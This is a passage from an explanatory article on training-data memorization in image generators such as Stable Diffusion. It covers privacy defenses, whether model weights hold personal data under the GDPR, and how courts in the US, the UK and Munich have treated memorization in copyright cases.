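A small *ε* means that the result would have been almost as likely without your picture. At *ε* = 0.1, including it can raise the probability of any outcome by only about a tenth. To achieve this, the training program caps how much each image can affect each adjustment of the weights, then adds random noise. The version that developers use for neural networks also allows a small probability that the *ε* limit fails. The guarantee weakens with repetition, because someone with ten pictures in the dataset gets a limit of 10*ε*,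 so deduplication is still useful.

When Nasr and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, training consistently failed to converge, even with *ε* around 50. At that level the formula allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is practically no protection. Training also failed when they used only the cap or only the noise. The team acknowledged that other researchers had already trained small diffusion models with differential privacy without losing much quality, so the failure of this setup doesn't prove that the method can't work.

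Experts still differed in emphasis in 2026. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), Georg Kaissis, a co-author of the Nature study, called differential privacy an effective safeguard against membership inference. Scardace and colleagues, who reviewed the work on medical generators, wrote more cautiously that it remains hard to tell whether such methods reduce memorization without making the images clinically useless.

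Much recent work tries to stop copying while the model generates a picture, which avoids retraining it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Memories* that memorized prompts make the unfinished picture change by unusually large amounts from one denoising step to the next. They estimated the normal range from a small set of ordinary prompts (for example, 50) and corrected any picture that went outside it. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the memorization rate to 0.0% and added about a hundredth of a second per image. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced copying by weakening a few of the components that connect the prompt to the picture.

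Such methods suit a company that runs its model on its own servers. They are much less effective once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can leave the safeguard out. The memorized picture can still be recovered from the weights, which also makes the legal position difficult.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including in some cases the right to have it erased. If a model's weights contain personal data, these rules can apply to anyone who stores or shares the model, even if it never reproduces that data. Otherwise, the rules apply only to training and to the model's outputs.

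In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view of language models, holding that they store no personal data and that merely storing one is therefore not processing under the GDPR (poklaszlo, 2024, *Do large language models store personal data?*). It based its analysis on how these models break text into fragments that are usually smaller than words (Hamburg DPA, 2024). The authority found that the trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals," according to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). The authority's paper covers only natural language, and its reasoning would be difficult to extend to Stable Diffusion, which produces a woman's portrait directly from her name.

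The law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position, also for language models. It argued that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it has memorized, and that retrieving them requires the right prompt. Whether the law should treat someone as identifiable then depends on how likely anyone is to use that prompt. This gives the objection about known captions some legal weight, because people might be unlikely to enter a long, obscure caption, though a person's name is an obvious prompt.

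In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of EU regulators, says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and asks national authorities to judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that the organization responsible for the model bears the burden of proof.

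Opinion in Germany then moved further from Hamburg's position. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models that memorize personal data are themselves personal data. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models and stated that they can reproduce personal information verbatim. Pesch (2025) reported, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority itself explicitly abandoned its view at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training.

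The EDPB's standard requires more than a low average, but it is less strict than Tramèr's because "insignificant" does not mean zero. It would probably be hard to show that the first version of Stable Diffusion meets it, because typing a name is a means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A newer model trained on deduplicated data might do better. Its developer would still need evidence, and a sample of ordinary outputs without copies would be weak evidence, because Verma and colleagues recovered so much from models whose outputs seemed almost free of copies.

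## The copyright argument

Whether a model's weights contain the pictures it can reproduce also matters in copyright law, where it is one of several questions. In MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä made a conditional claim: if artists can prove that Stable Diffusion "has copied their work without permission," Stability AI might have to compensate them. That is cautious enough. But a court could find copying at three different points, and a company that copied without permission may still have a defense. Her sentence therefore runs together four questions:

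1. Did the company copy the pictures in order to train the model? It has to download a picture before training on it. Extraction adds little here. A near-copy is strong evidence that the original was in the training data, but the public LAION dataset already lists the pictures used for Stable Diffusion.
2. Do the weights contain a copy? Extraction bears on this most directly, because the model redrew pictures that were in neither the prompt nor the noise.
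3. Is a generated picture a copy? US courts ask whether it is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original. That is a looser standard than the pixel test Nasr and colleagues used, so it can cover partial copies, though not imitations of style.
4. Does an exception apply? In the US the main one is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training takes only general patterns, which nobody owns. That argument is weaker for a picture that the model can hand to anyone who types its caption.

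So the finding could help artists, as Heikkilä wrote, but mainly with the second and third questions, and only for works the model has memorized.

### Who owns the copied pictures

Nasr and colleagues checked the licenses of the 107 images they extracted from Stable Diffusion. Of these, 35% (about 37) carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Another 61% (about 65) had no explicit notice, though the terms of the website that hosted them might still protect them.

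The 61% of pictures without a copyright notice are not free to use, because in most countries a picture has copyright from the moment someone makes it. A notice doesn't prove that whoever posted it owns the picture, so the 35% with one isn't a count of infringements.

Several of the remaining images had a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy them if they credit the source, link to the license and mark any changes. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz is one of these. Stable Diffusion reproduces it without the credit or the link, so a copy could violate even this permissive license.

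Only about a dozen of the images were art or graphics, but the finding concerns more copyright owners than that suggests, because photographers own rights in their portraits just as illustrators do in their drawings. Judging by the mix of images, the result looks more useful to a photo agency like Getty than to the illustrators who sued, although the researchers had not found any Getty pictures.

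### Both sides cite the same study

Carlini mentions the missing Getty pictures in his 2025 essay for lawyers who cite his work. He thinks they can conclude from that work only that models sometimes emit training data. A company can no longer argue that its model can't reproduce any training image, but an artist can't use the study to show that a model has copied a particular work. Carlini also warns against drawing any conclusion about copyright from the extraction rate, because his group was studying privacy, used prompts meant to bring out the worst case, and reported a minimum.

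One legal filing quotes Carlini as saying that diffusion models are "explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set." He accepts this as a description of how the models are trained, unlike GANs, which learn to fool a second network. But he objects to reading it as the purpose of the product, because no developer wants a model that only returns its training data.

A filing from the other side argues that researchers "have largely failed to extract expressive material," because only 109 of 175 million generated pictures were copies. Carlini objects to using 175 million as the denominator, as described earlier, and adds that a search designed around copyright might have found far more. A filing for Getty says Stable Diffusion sometimes memorizes and regenerates particular images. Carlini calls this accurate but doubts that it helps Getty much.

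The search was as likely to find a much-repeated painting as a much-repeated portrait, so Carlini is perhaps too modest when he writes that the group was looking for faces and other private information. The more serious limitation for copyright is the strict definition of a copy, which excludes partial copies like the sofa that Somepalli and colleagues found.

He advises lawyers to collect their own evidence. Artists can do this with Stable Diffusion, because its weights are public and the same search works on the captions of their own pictures. Most would probably find nothing. Still, the method is likely to be more useful to them than the published list of copies, since they can use it to check their own work.

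Programmers suing over GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, cited Carlini and others' study of memorization in language models. The judge was unpersuaded, partly because the study didn't concern the programmers' own code. The programmers had also tried and failed to get Copilot to produce an identical copy of their code.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

Besides complaining about scraping, the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion's weights contained "compressed copies" of billions of images. Heikkilä left this allegation out, although the extraction result could help it more than any other part of their case. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed almost all of the artists' claims but let them proceed with the claim that Stability AI had copied pictures for training. He gave them a chance to explain what a compressed copy was and how the model could reconstruct a picture from it.

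Their amended complaint named ten artists, including Karla Ortiz and Greg Rutkowski, and added the AI company Runway as a defendant. It cited the extraction study to argue that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce protected parts of every one of the artists' registered works in the training data. The study doesn't support such a broad claim, because Nasr and colleagues extracted very few of the images they tried and don't report that any belonged to these artists.

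DeviantArt, an art website that offered its users a generator based on Stable Diffusion, used the same study to argue the opposite. It said the model could not plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' work if the researchers had found only 109 near-copies among the most-duplicated images. Judge Orrick rejected this argument in August 2024 in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote that the study was only one part of what made the artists' allegations plausible, and that the artists disputed what its sample size and results implied. It was too early to settle that dispute in DeviantArt's favor.

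Orrick was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asked only whether they added up to a plausible claim. He also refused Runway's request to consider the full text of three academic articles, because he would not use them to resolve disputed facts. The order is a modest success for the artists, since Orrick did not find that the weights contain their work or that the extraction study shows it.

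He did write that the claim doesn't fail at this stage just because the works are in Stable Diffusion only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations." He cited a legal treatise's comparison with a film, which is still a film when it is on videotape. The comparison works for a memorized picture, since the model can reproduce it. It is much less convincing for the great majority of training images, which nobody has recovered from the weights.

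The artists also relied on a boast by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. The file is far too small for this to be literally true, but Orrick counted the boast among the allegations that allowed the artists to claim that Stability AI had induced its users to infringe. He deferred the question of whether copying is a glitch, as the company maintains, or part of the design.

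The artists lost a claim under a US law that forbids removing copyright information, such as a signature or watermark, from a work in certain circumstances. Copies of their own work might have mattered more for this claim. Orrick dismissed it permanently because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. He acknowledged that courts disagree about whether the law requires an identical copy. If it does, even a near-copy like the Lotz portrait might not be enough.

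He postponed the fair use question until there is evidence to judge it on. A ruling by another court, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, may influence that decision. The court ruled against a legal research startup and stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers still expect its reasoning to come up in AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

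The next major step in the Andersen case is summary judgment, when the judge can decide claims on the evidence without a trial. The court has postponed the hearing to 17 February 2027. The artists' claim about training was the first to survive, and it doesn't require them to show that the model memorized anything. It is also likely to be the more practical claim for most artists. The MIT researchers whose work Semafor covered examined a model trained on public-domain art by 744 artists, and compared one of its pictures with the versions it would have produced without each artist in turn. They concluded that most outputs can't be traced to particular training data. If so, an artist whose work isn't memorized will struggle to show that an output copies it.

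### Getty v. Stability AI

Getty's UK case against Stability AI initially included claims about both training and outputs, but Getty dropped them by the end of the trial in June 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), which quotes the judgment at length, Getty did so because there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK, and the company had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing pictures. The court later formally dismissed the claims, but the judge had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could say she had ruled on them.

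That left a narrower claim about the weights. Under UK law, someone who imports or distributes an "article" can be liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy." An article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its pictures. It accepted that the finished weights did not store those pictures, but maintained that an infringing copy didn't have to.

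Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) rejected this argument on 4 November. She agreed with Getty that an article can be electronic, since authors would otherwise lose protection whenever someone distributed copies as files. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. She wrote that exposure to Getty's pictures had changed the model's weights, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works."

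This finding covers only the pictures Getty was suing over, which is what "Copyright Works" means in the judgment, and Getty had conceded that the weights did not store them. It doesn't contradict the experiment, because a model can contain the Lotz portrait and none of Getty's photographs. The judge also knew that memorization happens. According to Fast Data Science's *Getty vs Stability*, the two sides' experts explained in an agreed technical primer that models such as Stable Diffusion can be prone to it, and they cited the extraction study.

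According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the same experts agreed that the weights don't store the works directly or as pixel values, and pointed out that the weights are much smaller than the training data. The weights could still store a few memorized pictures in some other form. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the arguments about memorization as underdeveloped and suggests that better ones might have made the decision more complex. If Getty, like Carlini's group, had found no memorized Getty pictures, it probably had little evidence for a better argument.

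Getty had more success with its trade mark claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with "iStock" or "Getty Images" watermarks, and Smith found that a few of these infringed Getty's marks. The near-copy test would miss such pictures because the rest of the image is new. Stability AI argued that its users were responsible for the watermarks, but Wiggin reports that Smith disagreed because only the company had any meaningful control over whether they appeared. Her ruling on this point concerned trade marks, but the same dispute over responsibility would come up if a model produced a near-copy of a photograph.

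In December 2025, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the weights in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She called the issue a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers could differ and which no court had considered before. The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty is asking the court to find Stability AI liable for infringement in the UK. The court appears not to have given judgment by early December.

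If Getty wins, memorization may hardly matter to similar claims in the UK. The weights could be an infringing copy because of how Stability AI made them, even if nobody can extract a picture from them. If Getty loses, the owner of a picture that the model demonstrably reproduces could still argue that the weights contain a copy of it.

Getty is also suing Stability AI in the US, where it can pursue the training claim it had to drop in London. According to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*, Getty has said it will use findings of fact from the UK judgment in the US case, including the finding that its pictures were used for training in the US.

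### The rulings in Munich

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a seemingly opposite result in GEMA v. OpenAI. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The judges compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be chance. They held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that their presence in it was a reproduction under copyright law, even if it stored them only as probabilities spread across its weights.

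OpenAI could not rely on the German exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The judges reasoned that keeping whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analyzing them. They also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. In July 2026 the Munich court again treated memorization in a model as reproduction, this time in GEMA v. Suno, a case against the maker of an AI music generator.

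The Munich ruling differs from the London one mostly because of the evidence and what the parties conceded. GEMA showed that the model reproduced particular songs. Getty accepted that its pictures were not in the weights and argued that this didn't matter. Smith therefore never had to decide whether a memorized work counts as stored, which was the central question in Munich. Her rule that an infringing copy must contain a copy is compatible with the Munich ruling, because the judges there found that the model contained the lyrics.

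The law also accounts for some of the difference. Because Stability AI had trained its model abroad, Getty had to rely on the rules against importing and distributing infringing copies. GEMA could rely directly on the right to control reproduction, which in EU law covers whole or partial copies in any form. English law also treats electronic storage as copying, so the two laws may differ less than they appear to. But an English judge might not accept that a model stores a work just because it can produce it. Smith described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" they had learned, and a defendant could say the same of a memorized picture.

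In a footnote to the preprint, Nasr and colleagues wrote that technical and legal experts were still debating whether memorization means that a model "contains" its training data. Carlini went further in 2025, arguing that the model must have stored the Lotz portrait somewhere because it could not have reproduced the image by chance. The Munich court reasoned very similarly about lyrics. But his argument covers only that one photograph, not the millions of others that nobody has recovered.

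Courts may also decide some cases on a model's outputs, without settling what is in its weights. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That case concerns news articles, and the court doesn't have to follow its adviser. But if it does, the owner of a memorized picture might need to show only that the model reproduces it.
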